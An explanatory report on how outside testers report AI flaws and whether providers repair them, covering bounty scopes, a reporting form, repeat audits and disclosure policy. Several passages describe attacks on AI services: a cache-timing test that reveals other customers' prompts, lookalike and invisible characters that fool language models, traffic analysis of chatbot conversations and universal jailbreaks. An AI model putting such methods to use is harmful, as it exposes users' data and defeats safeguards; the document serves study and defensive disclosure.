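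An ordinary false answer from Claude doesn't fit either program. The user can email Anthropic, but its bounty policy gives one address for safety issues and jailbreaks, and its page on voluntary commitments gives another. A harmless mistake about a space mission isn't obviously a safety issue, so the feedback button is probably the better choice.

None of the three companies offers a standing reward for reporting ordinary wrong answers. They have channels that can receive such reports, but these suit a user with one bad answer better than a tester who has measured a pattern of errors.

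### Why providers exclude wrong answers, and what critics reply

In the policies that Piao and colleagues read, the most common reason for not accepting reports was a lack of demonstrable impact, cited by eight vendors. Amazon, for example, saw "no clear application security impact" in problems such as hallucinations. Seven vendors regarded such behavior as expected from a language model, and five said the problems can't be reproduced consistently.

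OpenAI's main reason has been that nobody can fix these problems one at a time. When the company launched its first bounty in 2023, it said that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. The clause about "discrete remediation steps" in the 2026 program shows that the company has relaxed this position but not abandoned it. Google's earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly distinguish security vulnerabilities, which require a fix, from abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features" and call for protections around the feature. Google still accepted reports of abuse risks under those rules, despite the lack of a simple fix.

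More recently, Google told SecurityWeek that it doesn't consider a reward program the right format for content problems, because the aim is to encourage reports of security and abuse issues and reward them promptly. Cost is another argument for excluding content problems. At $100 each, the 2,609 contradicted claims that Xu and colleagues' program flagged would have cost Google about $260,000, more than half of the $430,000 that researchers had earned for flaws in its AI products by October 2025. Testers could have produced more such claims the following month.

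Critics reply that the excluded flaws cause much of the known harm. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with about 320 incidents involving vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incidents came from a public database that relies heavily on the press, so it probably overrepresents newsworthy failures and misses security holes that companies fixed quietly. Still, the gap is so large that this bias is unlikely to explain all of it.

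Longpre and Appel want providers to widen their programs to include safety and trustworthiness. Some academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted said that flattery or subtle misinformation can look minor in one conversation but become severe across a whole society. A triage team that judges each transcript separately will therefore rank these problems too low.

Piao and colleagues are more cautious. They point out that nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct a false or abusive sentence, and that expecting AI companies to prevent such harm is new. They want vendors to provide dedicated channels for safety reports, monitor trends and share data with outside researchers, but they don't argue that bounties should cover content problems. Separating reporting channels from bounties seems right. Vendors have good reason not to pay for each wrong answer when flaws are hard to repair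 and more examples are easy to find, but that doesn't justify leaving testers without a channel for submitting a documented pattern and discussing it with someone.

### Twelve reporting systems compared

Outsiders can also report errors to organizations other than the provider. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and incidents. OpenAI runs two of them, and Google and Anthropic run one each. These four accept only reports about the company's own systems. The other eight accept reports about any company's systems and include security coordinators such as CERT/CC, public databases of incidents and vulnerabilities, and 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty program for AI flaws.

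The 12 reporting systems vary greatly in how much work they require. OpenAI's security form has seven fields, four of them compulsory. The form for MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, has 53 fields, 15 of them compulsory. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, requires 18 to 20 fields. Only three systems (Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's) allow anonymous reports. Nine have a route to public disclosure, and eight have a process for coordinating with other organizations.

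Even long forms can omit details that an engineer needs. Most of the reporting systems collect only the model's name, or leave the reporter to add the version and channel in a free-text box. Recipients also said that they need to know for triage whether a flaw is already public or soon will be, but only CERT/CC and Google asked about this.

Scope also limits where the Artemis error can be reported. It isn't a security vulnerability, and nobody has shown that it harmed anyone, so the best category for it is "hazard". Five of the 12 systems accept hazards, but none of those five is run by a company that could correct the answer. A database entry can still help other people recognize a pattern, but someone has to tell Google separately.

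Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know these channels existed, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers often add to the confusion by having two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. Reporting a flaw that affects several companies takes more work. Anthropic's old disclosure policy, for example, asked researchers to send a separate report to every affected organization. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that notifying a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

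### One report, from the first question to the recipients

FLARE-AI is an attempt to replace those dozen forms with one. Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues showed early versions to 49 experts from 32 organizations. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Security researchers tried the form on real flaws they had found earlier.

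The experts disagreed about how long the reporting form should be. People who report flaws wanted a short form, because a long one would put them off, while people who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on. The compromise has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and shows further questions only when earlier answers make them relevant. The form also includes an "unknown" option for reporters who can't identify the model, and separate severity ratings for individuals and for society.

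Take the Artemis report. The first step consists of three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone with bad intent use it? Does it involve child sexual abuse material? For Artemis all three answers are no, so the form treats the report as a hazard and omits the questions about attackers. (A yes to the third would stop the submission and direct the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such material can itself be a crime.)

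The next fields are for the tester's contact details, which are optional, and the affected system. The tester can name AI Overviews but should choose "unknown" for the exact version of Gemini. The field for the kinds of harm comes before the description because the experts thought that choosing a category first would help people write a more useful description. The form also links to the company's policies so that the tester can identify one that the output may violate. The obvious choice would be Google's statement that AI Overviews present information backed up by top web results, even if the form doesn't link to it.

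The description and evidence determine whether an engineer can do anything with the report. Combining what developers told Longpre and colleagues with the standard report that Longpre and Appel propose, a useful report on the Artemis error would contain roughly this:

| What the provider needs | What the Artemis report could supply |
|---|---|
| System, version and channel | AI Overview on the Google Search website; model version unknown |
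| Time and place | Exact time of the query; sent from Virginia |
| Steps to reproduce | The exact query, typed into a fresh browser without cookies |
| Observed output | Full text of the overview, with its links and a screenshot |
| Expected output, and why | A flyby instead of an orbit, with a saved copy of the cited page |
| Frequency | Number of wrong overviews in, say, 50 repeats, and in 50 more with other wordings |
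| Extent of the pattern | Results for similar questions about other space missions |
| How the tester judged the answers | A language model flagged the claim and a person checked it |
| Publication | Already public, in the auditors' released data |

Xu and colleagues' audit already supplies several of these entries. Measuring the frequency and extent of the pattern would take more queries, but these are probably the most valuable part of the report. If the error appears in 30 of 50 repeats, an engineer can reproduce it in a few minutes and later check whether a repair worked. If it appears in none of the 50, the tester should include that in the report too, because the engineer would otherwise waste time on it and may trust the tester less.

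The saved copy of the cited page lets Google check the claim without repeating the tester's work or relying on a model judge. Some companies set their own conditions for reports. Three of the vendors that Piao and colleagues class as active supporters ask researchers to suggest a fix, and some policies require researchers to disclose any use of AI in preparing the report. An automated auditor would almost always have to disclose this.

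The standard of evidence for a security vulnerability is a working demonstration. OpenAI told researchers that a reliable proof of concept helps its engineers because it isolates the bug, shows when an attacker can exploit it and demonstrates the impact. For a behavioral flaw, a set of repeated queries with a count of failures serves much the same purpose.

In the last step, the reporter downloads the finished report and chooses who should get it. FLARE-AI writes the report in JSON-LD, a format with labeled fields that other programs can read. One field identifies the affected system, so the software can preselect recipients, in this case Google and perhaps one or more public databases, and the reporter can change the selection. FLARE-AI is then meant to send the report through each recipient's API or official email address, converting it to the recipient's format where necessary. By default,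 it doesn't keep a copy on its server. Reporters can also send the downloaded file themselves.

If a tester finds a flaw in Claude while using Cursor, a report to both Anthropic and Cursor's maker would be more useful than a report to only one of them. Cursor's maker may be able to work around the flaw, but only Anthropic can change the model, and other products that use Claude may have the same flaw. A single report could reach both companies if it names the model as well as the product.

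Most of this delivery system was not yet working when Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre announced the public demo on July 1, 2026. The demo produced the report and the list of recipients, but it delivered reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them, and the reporter still had to send the file to the others. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research the question of whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

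### Standard reports, broader programs and a coordination center

FLARE-AI carries out part of a plan proposed in a 2025 paper. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, written by 34 people from universities, companies and nonprofits, argues that AI needs reporting arrangements comparable to those in software security. According to a summary by two of them, Longpre and Appel, testers would fill out a standard flaw report, providers would run disclosure programs with a broad scope and a safe harbor for good-faith research, and a Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports to everyone affected.

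The standard report is the furthest along. FLARE-AI's format covers the main items in the proposal, including how often an output occurs. Longpre and colleagues designed it to work with the formats of CERT/CC and the AI Vulnerability Database. But a common format saves little work until providers accept it in place of their own forms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but that doesn't commit them to using it.

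Providers have made uneven progress toward broader reporting programs. Longpre and Appel recommend an interface through which testers can report anonymously and stay in contact while the provider reproduces and repairs the flaw. They consider an email address alone inadequate, but that is what Anthropic offers for safety problems outside its bounties. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty expands coverage by paying for some harms that involve no conventional security flaw. But it focuses on abuse and agents, and a well-documented pattern of false medical answers could qualify only under the case-by-case clause.

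The coordination center doesn't exist in the form proposed. It would send reports to data suppliers, hosts and government agencies as well as model developers and app makers. For sensitive flaws, it would also set the length of the embargo and handle requests to extend it. FLARE-AI can help forward reports, but it has no staff to do the rest of a coordinator's work. CERT/CC does that work for software and has begun to take on AI vulnerabilities. When a behavioral flaw affects several companies, the tester usually still has to coordinate the disclosure.

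## Do providers repair what outsiders report?

A well-documented report that reaches the right company helps users only if the company then changes something. Outsiders seldom learn whether it did, because most of them test a service once, publish their results and don't test it again. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, regulators and others. Only some of these audits led to the results the auditors wanted, such as a redesigned product, a recall or a new rule. A few auditors have retested services and found anything from large repairs to almost none.

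### Gender Shades

The best-documented repair followed Gender Shades, an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of services that classify faces in photos as male or female. In May 2017 they used the same access as any paying developer to test the APIs of Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii.

Most existing collections of test photographs contained few women or few people with darker skin, so a service could score well on those collections and still do badly on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from photographs of members of parliament. Of the faces in it, 44.6% were women's and 46.4% had darker skin on a scale that dermatologists use. The auditors calculated separate error rates for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men, and all three services had their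 highest error rate on darker-skinned women.

On December 19, 2017, the auditors sent their paper to the three companies and told them when it would be published. They had removed the company names so that no company could identify a competitor's results. The names became public 52 days later, on February 9, 2018, when *The New York Times* reported the findings. The procedure closely followed coordinated disclosure in software security, except that the auditors were reporting biased error rates instead of a security flaw.

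All three companies released new versions. On August 21, 2018, researchers ran the benchmark again and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Days from notice to new version | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap between best and worst group, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 66 | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | 189 | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
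| Face++ | 190 | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | no notice | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | no notice | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5 points |

The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies but remained higher than for any other group. Amazon misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.5%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

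### Did the audit cause the repairs?

Amazon and Kairos make a poor control group for what happens without an audit, because nobody had run the benchmark on them in 2017. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 50% then, it fell by more than IBM's did, although Amazon had received no notice. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how fast the two companies were improving. They also didn't choose the companies at random. They picked Amazon because police were using its product, and Kairos because it had engaged publicly with Gender Shades, so Kairos certainly knew about the audit.

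The companies' own statements are better evidence. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, and IBM had new results ready for Buolamwini to present when the study came out. The largest gains were also in the group the audit had singled out, although that group had the most room to improve. The audit probably at least hastened the repairs at IBM and Microsoft. For Face++, the evidence is mostly timing, partly because the researchers looked only at English-language statements.

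IBM's account of its repair also shows why outsiders should measure error rates themselves. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the benchmark, but the repeat audit found 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%. A developer who used every answer would have seen an error rate closer to 16.97%.

### The prompt-caching audit

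Gender Shades reported a flaw in how models behaved, and the companies had to improve a model to repair it. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a fault in the service around the model. When a prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, a provider can save time by reusing computation stored in a cache. If all customers share the cache, one customer can send a prompt and infer from a fast reply that someone else recently sent one with the same beginning.

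To test for this, one account sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters, up to 25 times, so that the provider may cache it. A second account then sends a prompt in which the first 95% is identical, and records how long the first token takes to arrive. For comparison, the researchers also time prompts that are entirely new. They collect 250 times of each kind and calculate the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

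D = max over t of [F₁(t) − F₂(t)],

where F₁(t) is the share of repeated prompts answered within t seconds and F₂(t) is the same share for new prompts. If 70% of the repeated prompts but only 20% of the new ones get a reply within 0.3 seconds, D is at least 0.5. Without caching, the two sets of times come from the same distribution and D should be small. Gu and colleagues set a very strict threshold, at which a false alarm should occur about once in 100 million tests. With 250 times of each kind, a D of roughly 0.28 is enough to cross it.

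They began with a single account, then used two accounts in one organization, and finally two accounts with no connection. They tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 and detected prompt caching at eight. Seven of these shared a cache among all customers on at least one model: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. OpenAI did so for an embedding model, but shared GPT-4o mini's cache only within an organization. Anthropic, the eighth provider, also shared only within organizations. Both companies had documented their sharing within organizations, which suggests that the test works. However, it missed caching at DeepSeek, whose API reports cache hits, so a negative result doesn't prove that a provider isn't caching.

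In October 2024, Gu and colleagues notified all eight providers and gave them 60 days before publication, but ended up waiting longer. At least five made changes, such as ending the sharing between organizations and updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out. The count doesn't separate providers that changed the service from any that only updated their documentation. It is based on what the researchers knew, not on a second audit of all the providers.

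This is still a good response to a private report with no press campaign behind it, and the kind of fault probably helped. Anyone could reproduce the result for less than $10 per test, and a privacy leak is clearly a security team's responsibility. The leak was also easy to repair. Giving each user a separate cache removes it and, according to Gu and colleagues, should keep most of the speed, because different users rarely send long prompts with the same beginning.

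### When providers do little or nothing

Other reports of security vulnerabilities have had mixed results. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack that extracts hidden details of a commercial model through its API, and all the affected products had protections in place before publication. Providers responded less completely to *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), which shows that someone who watches encrypted traffic can often guess the topic of a chatbot conversation from the size and timing of the data packets. OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft (where both researchers work) introduced protections, but other providers declined or didn't reply. None of the three remedies the researchers tested blocked the attack completely.

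*Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024) describes a much weaker response. Computers store text as numerical codes, and characters with different codes can look the same on a screen. An attacker can swap a letter for a lookalike from another alphabet, insert characters that have no width, or add control characters that change the order in which text appears. The sentence still looks ordinary to a person, but the altered codes may cause a language model to mistranslate it or fail to flag it as hate speech. Boucher and colleagues told the affected companies and suggested defenses. More than two years later, the companies had made "virtually no changes". The exception was Google Translate, which had become resistant to lookalike and invisible characters but not to control characters.

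The same group then found that these tricks also work on source code. In an attack the group called Trojan Source, a program looks harmless to a human reviewer while the computer runs something different. According to Light Blue Touchpaper, the Cambridge security researchers' blog, the group disclosed its findings to four suppliers of large language systems and 19 suppliers of software tools. The software suppliers were much more responsive. After a 99-day coordinated disclosure, three code repositories, four code editors and several compilers introduced defenses, although Oracle closed the report about Java as "Not a Bug".

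Boucher offers several reasons for the difference: retraining a large model is slow and expensive, data scientists are less used to shipping urgent patches than programmers are, and security teams and language teams can each expect the other to act. The difficulty of retraining can't be the whole explanation, because one suggested defense was to clean up the text before the model receives it, which avoids retraining. The researchers also put more effort into disclosing Trojan Source. They only wrote to company contacts about the language systems, but for Trojan Source they also worked through CERT/CC and obtained CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for software vulnerabilities. Boucher noticed that recipients were more attentive once the messages included these numbers. The way the researchers reported the problems with the language systems may therefore explain some of the silence.

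Even a willing provider may not be able to repair a model completely. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, warns that patches for machine-learning vulnerabilities often fix only part of the problem and can be expensive or make the system perform worse. It recommends that people disclosing vulnerabilities emphasize ways to limit the harm instead of waiting for a patch.

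Repairs of ordinary wrong answers are even harder to trace. Pinjia He and colleagues released their collection of errors by Google Translate and Bing Microsoft Translator in July 2019 and later noticed that some of the translations had improved, though they don't say how many. The companies may have used the collection, but both were also updating their translators regularly, and a new version would have corrected some of the sentences anyway.

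### Repeated tests of AI answers about the news

In December 2024 the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and had journalists grade the answers. It repeated the test with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) in May and June 2025, as one of 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports the results.

The journalists graded 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common was poor sourcing, which affected 31% of answers, and 20% had significant problems with accuracy. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. The prompts told the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, so the sourcing figures may not apply to ordinary questions.

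The first round involved only the BBC, so a fair comparison has to leave out the other broadcasters:

| Significant problems in answers graded by the BBC | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Missing context | 22% | 13% |
| Confusing opinion with fact | 12% | 3% |

The BBC graded 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. With samples of this size, the overall fall of 14 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 6-point fall in accuracy problems could be. These figures are also averages across assistants. Gemini's accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity didn't improve on accuracy.

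The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the companies' response to the BBC. The second round used new questions, which may have been easier. It also used free versions of the assistants, while the first used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity. If the free versions were weaker, the real improvement was larger than the table shows. All four companies also had commercial reasons to improve their products whether or not the BBC complained.

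Besides reporting errors, the EBU published a toolkit for developers with a checklist for good answers and a taxonomy of errors to monitor and fix. It also asked the companies to publish their own results regularly by language and market. There is little public evidence of what the companies did with the toolkit. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* could report only earlier company statements, such as Google's statement that it welcomes feedback on Gemini. In July 2026, the EBU called for enforceable accountability for the accuracy of AI-generated news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The coverage still cited the 45% figure, which described products from more than a year earlier.

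By contrast, another repeated test found that chatbots' rate of false information nearly doubled between August 2024 and August 2025. The test, cited by the EBU, comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. Over the same year, the share of questions that the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. A chatbot that answers more questions has more chances to be wrong, so its error rate can rise even if its knowledge has improved.

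Chatbots seemed to do better a year later. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories but that AI summaries above search results did worse. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that every chatbot caught the false premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. These questions differ from the BBC's, so the results can't be combined into a trend. There is no trend for AI Overviews either, because Xu and colleagues audited them only once.

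The kinds of errors may also be changing. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, and so lend some legitimacy to conspiracy theories. A repeat audit that checks only facts would record this as an improvement.

### Repairing the examples or the failure

If a provider is told about 50 wrong answers and its service gets all 50 questions right a month later, the provider may have repaired the underlying failure or may have fixed only those 50 answers. Google's removal of the liver-test summaries was closer to the second, since it missed some wordings of the queries.

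A held-back test set can distinguish the two. The tester writes, say, 400 questions that fit the pattern and divides them at random into two halves. One half goes to the provider with the report, and the tester keeps the other half private. After the provider announces a repair, the tester runs both halves again. The results might look like this:

| | Wrong before the report | Wrong afterwards, if only the examples were repaired | Wrong afterwards, if the pattern was repaired |
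|---|---|---|---|
| 200 disclosed questions | 80 | 4 | 4 |
| 200 held-back questions | 80 | 76 | 6 |

The disclosed questions give the same result in both cases, so only the held-back ones are informative. A fall from 80 failures to 76 could easily be chance. If failures fall to six, the failure rate for questions of this kind is now probably between 1% and 6%, down from about 40%.

The tester has to make the division before knowing which answers are wrong. A chatbot's answers can change from one day to the next, as the title of Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* suggests. If a service gets each of 100 questions wrong half of the time, about 50 answers will be wrong on the first run, and the tester reports those. When the tester runs the same 50 questions again, only about 25 answers will be wrong, even if the provider has done nothing. A tester who follows up only on the reported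 failures will therefore mistake this drop for a repair. Running every question several times, including those the service answered correctly at first, avoids this mistake.

Questions that a tester keeps private are not entirely secret, because the provider's logs contain everything the tester has sent. For the second round, it is safer to write new questions from the same description and have people or a different model write some of them, so that the provider can't succeed just by learning one model's style. The Gender Shades researchers didn't share their benchmark with the companies or the public between the two audits. But their paper contained enough information to rebuild it, as IBM did, and they acknowledge that a company could have tuned its service to the faces in the benchmark.

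Improvement on new questions of the same kind is also weak evidence of improvement on other tasks. In 2019 the US standards institute NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms, mostly on whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces. This problem remained even though three companies had improved their gender classification.

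The follow-up is more useful if it also includes unrelated questions or puts the same questions to a rival service. If errors fall just as much in those cases, a general improvement in the technology explains the drop better than the report does. It also helps to count withheld answers separately from right and wrong ones, because a provider could eliminate wrong answers about blood tests by refusing all questions about them. That may be a sensible precaution, but users would also lose the correct answers they relied on.

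Withholding some questions need not slow the repair, because the provider still gets a full description of the pattern and plenty of examples. If a withheld question reveals a different and more dangerous flaw, the tester should report that flaw at once and replace the question.

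## Should the provider be told before the public?

A tester who has documented a failure and knows which company can fix it still has to decide when to tell the public. Software security researchers have mostly settled on a compromise in which they warn the company privately and publish the details after a deadline. That compromise assumes an attacker could profit from the details, but an attacker couldn't use the fact that an AI Overview is wrong about Artemis II to harm anyone.

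### A deadline, immediate publication or consent

Companies that look for security holes usually tell the vendor first. Mindgard, a firm that tests the security of AI systems, gives the usual reasoning in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*: the organization best placed to fix a fault should have the opportunity to do so and protect its users, but public disclosure is also "vital to a healthy cybersecurity ecosystem". A deadline stops the vendor from postponing publication forever. Under the *Responsible disclosure policy* of HiddenLayer, another AI security firm, a vendor that doesn't acknowledge a report within 15 days counts as non-responsive, and HiddenLayer publishes the details after 45 days. AI developers also report the faults they find to the vendor. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) commits the company to telling outside maintainers about faults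 it discovers in their software, including those its AI agents find.

The case for publishing immediately is strongest for flaws that users can avoid once they know about them. If a chatbot encourages delusions, a public warning lets people choose a different product right away and gives attackers little they can use. Transluce, the nonprofit that trains agents to search for failures, accepts this as a reason to publish without notifying the provider first. Some academic auditors, such as Xu and colleagues, seem to do the same without a stated policy.

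OpenAI and Anthropic take a third position in their bounties for jailbreaks that extract information about biological and similar weapons. Participants must keep their findings confidential indefinitely unless the company consents to release them. The argument for these terms is that a working jailbreak is dangerous in the wrong hands, so the company that can block it should control who learns about it.

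### How Transluce decides

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 27, 2026, sets a deadline for some flaws and leaves the rest to case-by-case judgment. Transluce calls a reproducible flaw a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious actors could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and a specific, feasible technical fix exists. Leaks of user data would normally qualify, as would a small minority of weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks.

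Transluce generally discloses such vulnerabilities to the developer before the public, particularly if there is evidence that this order will reduce harm. If the system is publicly available, Transluce generally won't delay publication more than 60 days after notifying the developer, though the two can agree on a longer period if the developer is making a good-faith effort to repair the flaw. Transluce could also publish sooner, for example on day 20 if the repair is finished by then. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same flaw, and companies that host the affected model.

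Most of what Transluce studies falls into its other category, behavioral flaws, which includes flattery, deception, manipulation and poor responses to users in a mental health crisis. Here it promises no notice and decides each case on "factors like" these:

1. whether a reasonable, specific and feasible technical fix exists, or the flaw is an unsolved scientific problem;
2. whether the provider is likely to fix the flaw within a reasonable period of advance notice;
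3. whether keeping the flaw private during that period helps or harms public safety, given that publicity may help consumers pick safer products without meaningfully helping malicious actors.

Transluce doesn't rank these factors, and it leaves out obvious ones such as the number of people affected, the severity of the harm and the tester's confidence in the finding, although its use of the word "like" means the list may not be complete.

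Transluce also allows itself five exceptions. It may withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially for open-weight models, since nobody can patch the copies that people have already downloaded. It may keep back some of its examples to check later whether a repair covers the whole pattern. It may redact personal information. It may also skip advance notice to companies that retaliate against researchers, or that have no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor. The last exception could apply to many companies, since more than a third of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied had no visible reporting channel.

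The last exception is for binding agreements. If Transluce gets privileged access to a system under a confidentiality agreement, the agreement can override the policy, and Transluce promises only to follow the policy's spirit in good faith. A developer could therefore use a contract to gain control over publication that it would not have under the policy.

### AEF-1, the standard behind the policy

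Transluce designed its policy to be consistent with requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations of AI. It requires evaluators to publish and implement a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover in such evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside testing organizations, issued AEF-1 in December 2025 as its first standard, with the full title *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members of the Forum, including the research organizations METR and RAND, and notes that the European AI Office endorsed the standard's key provisions. Transluce is following a rule from its own network, since its *Governance* page says that it founded the Forum and chairs it.

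*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) summarizes the rest of AEF-1 as requiring that evaluators have enough technical access, computing power and time, and autonomy over the scope, methods and presentation of results. The minimum access is open-ended queries, and the ideal is access to a model's internals. An evaluator without that autonomy can't control when the results are published either.

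SecureBio, a Forum member that tests models for biological risks, shows how advance notice can work without giving the developer a veto. It sends developers its reports before publication so that they can point out confidential business information, but they can't have results removed for being unfavorable. When SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

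Outsiders can more easily check whether an evaluator treats all companies alike when it follows a published policy than when it decides case by case. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest have large gaps. The checklist has a question about whether staff on an evaluation also work for the provider, but none about whether they recently left it or are discussing a job there. In an assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, METR answered "No" to that question although one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. An evaluator who wants more access or a job has a motive to decide that a flaw should stay private for a long time, though none of this shows that anyone has delayed a finding as a favor.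 Evaluators could make such favors easier to spot by stating in every report when they notified the provider.

### The dispute over confidentiality agreements

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue against requiring the provider's consent to disclosure. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release. Both would probably benefit from the better-paid and more open programs they propose, but the contract terms they quote are clear. Participants in Anthropic's bounty may not reveal a jailbreak to anyone else without the company's "express consent", even after the company has resolved it. Under OpenAI's terms, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA" (a non-disclosure agreement).

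These terms may prevent a researcher from warning a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the agreements ambiguous on this point. They also object that the agreements keep governments and the public from learning how common such weaknesses are or how quickly companies repair them. Researchers who refuse to sign have no safe way to report the most dangerous jailbreaks, and some publish them on social media instead.

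Their second complaint is that companies grade the severity of reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. One developer might put a flaw in its top category that another would consider minor. Companies also like to advertise that their models resisted outside testing, which gives them a reason to understate severity. In Gleave's experience, developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute its severity ratings, set the repair schedule themselves and don't guarantee that they will act.

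Some reports get no answer. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI (now SpaceXAI), with redacted evidence of extremely dangerous answers, and received only an automated reply. A publication deadline would not have helped much. HiddenLayer can pressure a silent vendor because it is willing to publish the details after 45 days, but publishing a working method for extracting weapons information could hurt people who have nothing to do with the vendor. A researcher can still publicly report that the company didn't respond, as Barton-Cooper did ten months later.

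Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept providers' main reason for confidentiality, which is that criminals could use a jailbreak before the company has closed it. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information would be useful to malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its Canadian counterpart argues for maximum transparency but would withhold dangerous datasets and insights about jailbreaks, to prevent misuse and to keep test material out of training data.

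The danger is a good reason to keep the exact prompts and harmful answers secret, in some cases permanently, since instructions for a weapon stay dangerous after the model stops giving them out. Even a repaired jailbreak may work on another company's model, which makes it more important to tell that company. It is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from learning, a year later, that a flaw existed and took four months to repair. Commercial sensitivity is a reason to restrict what evaluators publish after a company has shown them internal documents, but it hardly applies to someone who found a flaw through an ordinary account.

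Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set period. They also want exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers, published grading criteria, and an independent expert to hear appeals. These terms seem workable, because Anthropic has already adopted some of them for jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model that help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report such a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other vendors, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic has also published a grading scale for these jailbreaks, which it developed with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, since the US government had reportedly suspended access to the model days after its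 launch.

Google has a different reason for rejecting disclosure programs for jailbreaks. It says fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. If Google is right, a long embargo achieves little, because the flaw will still be there when the embargo ends.

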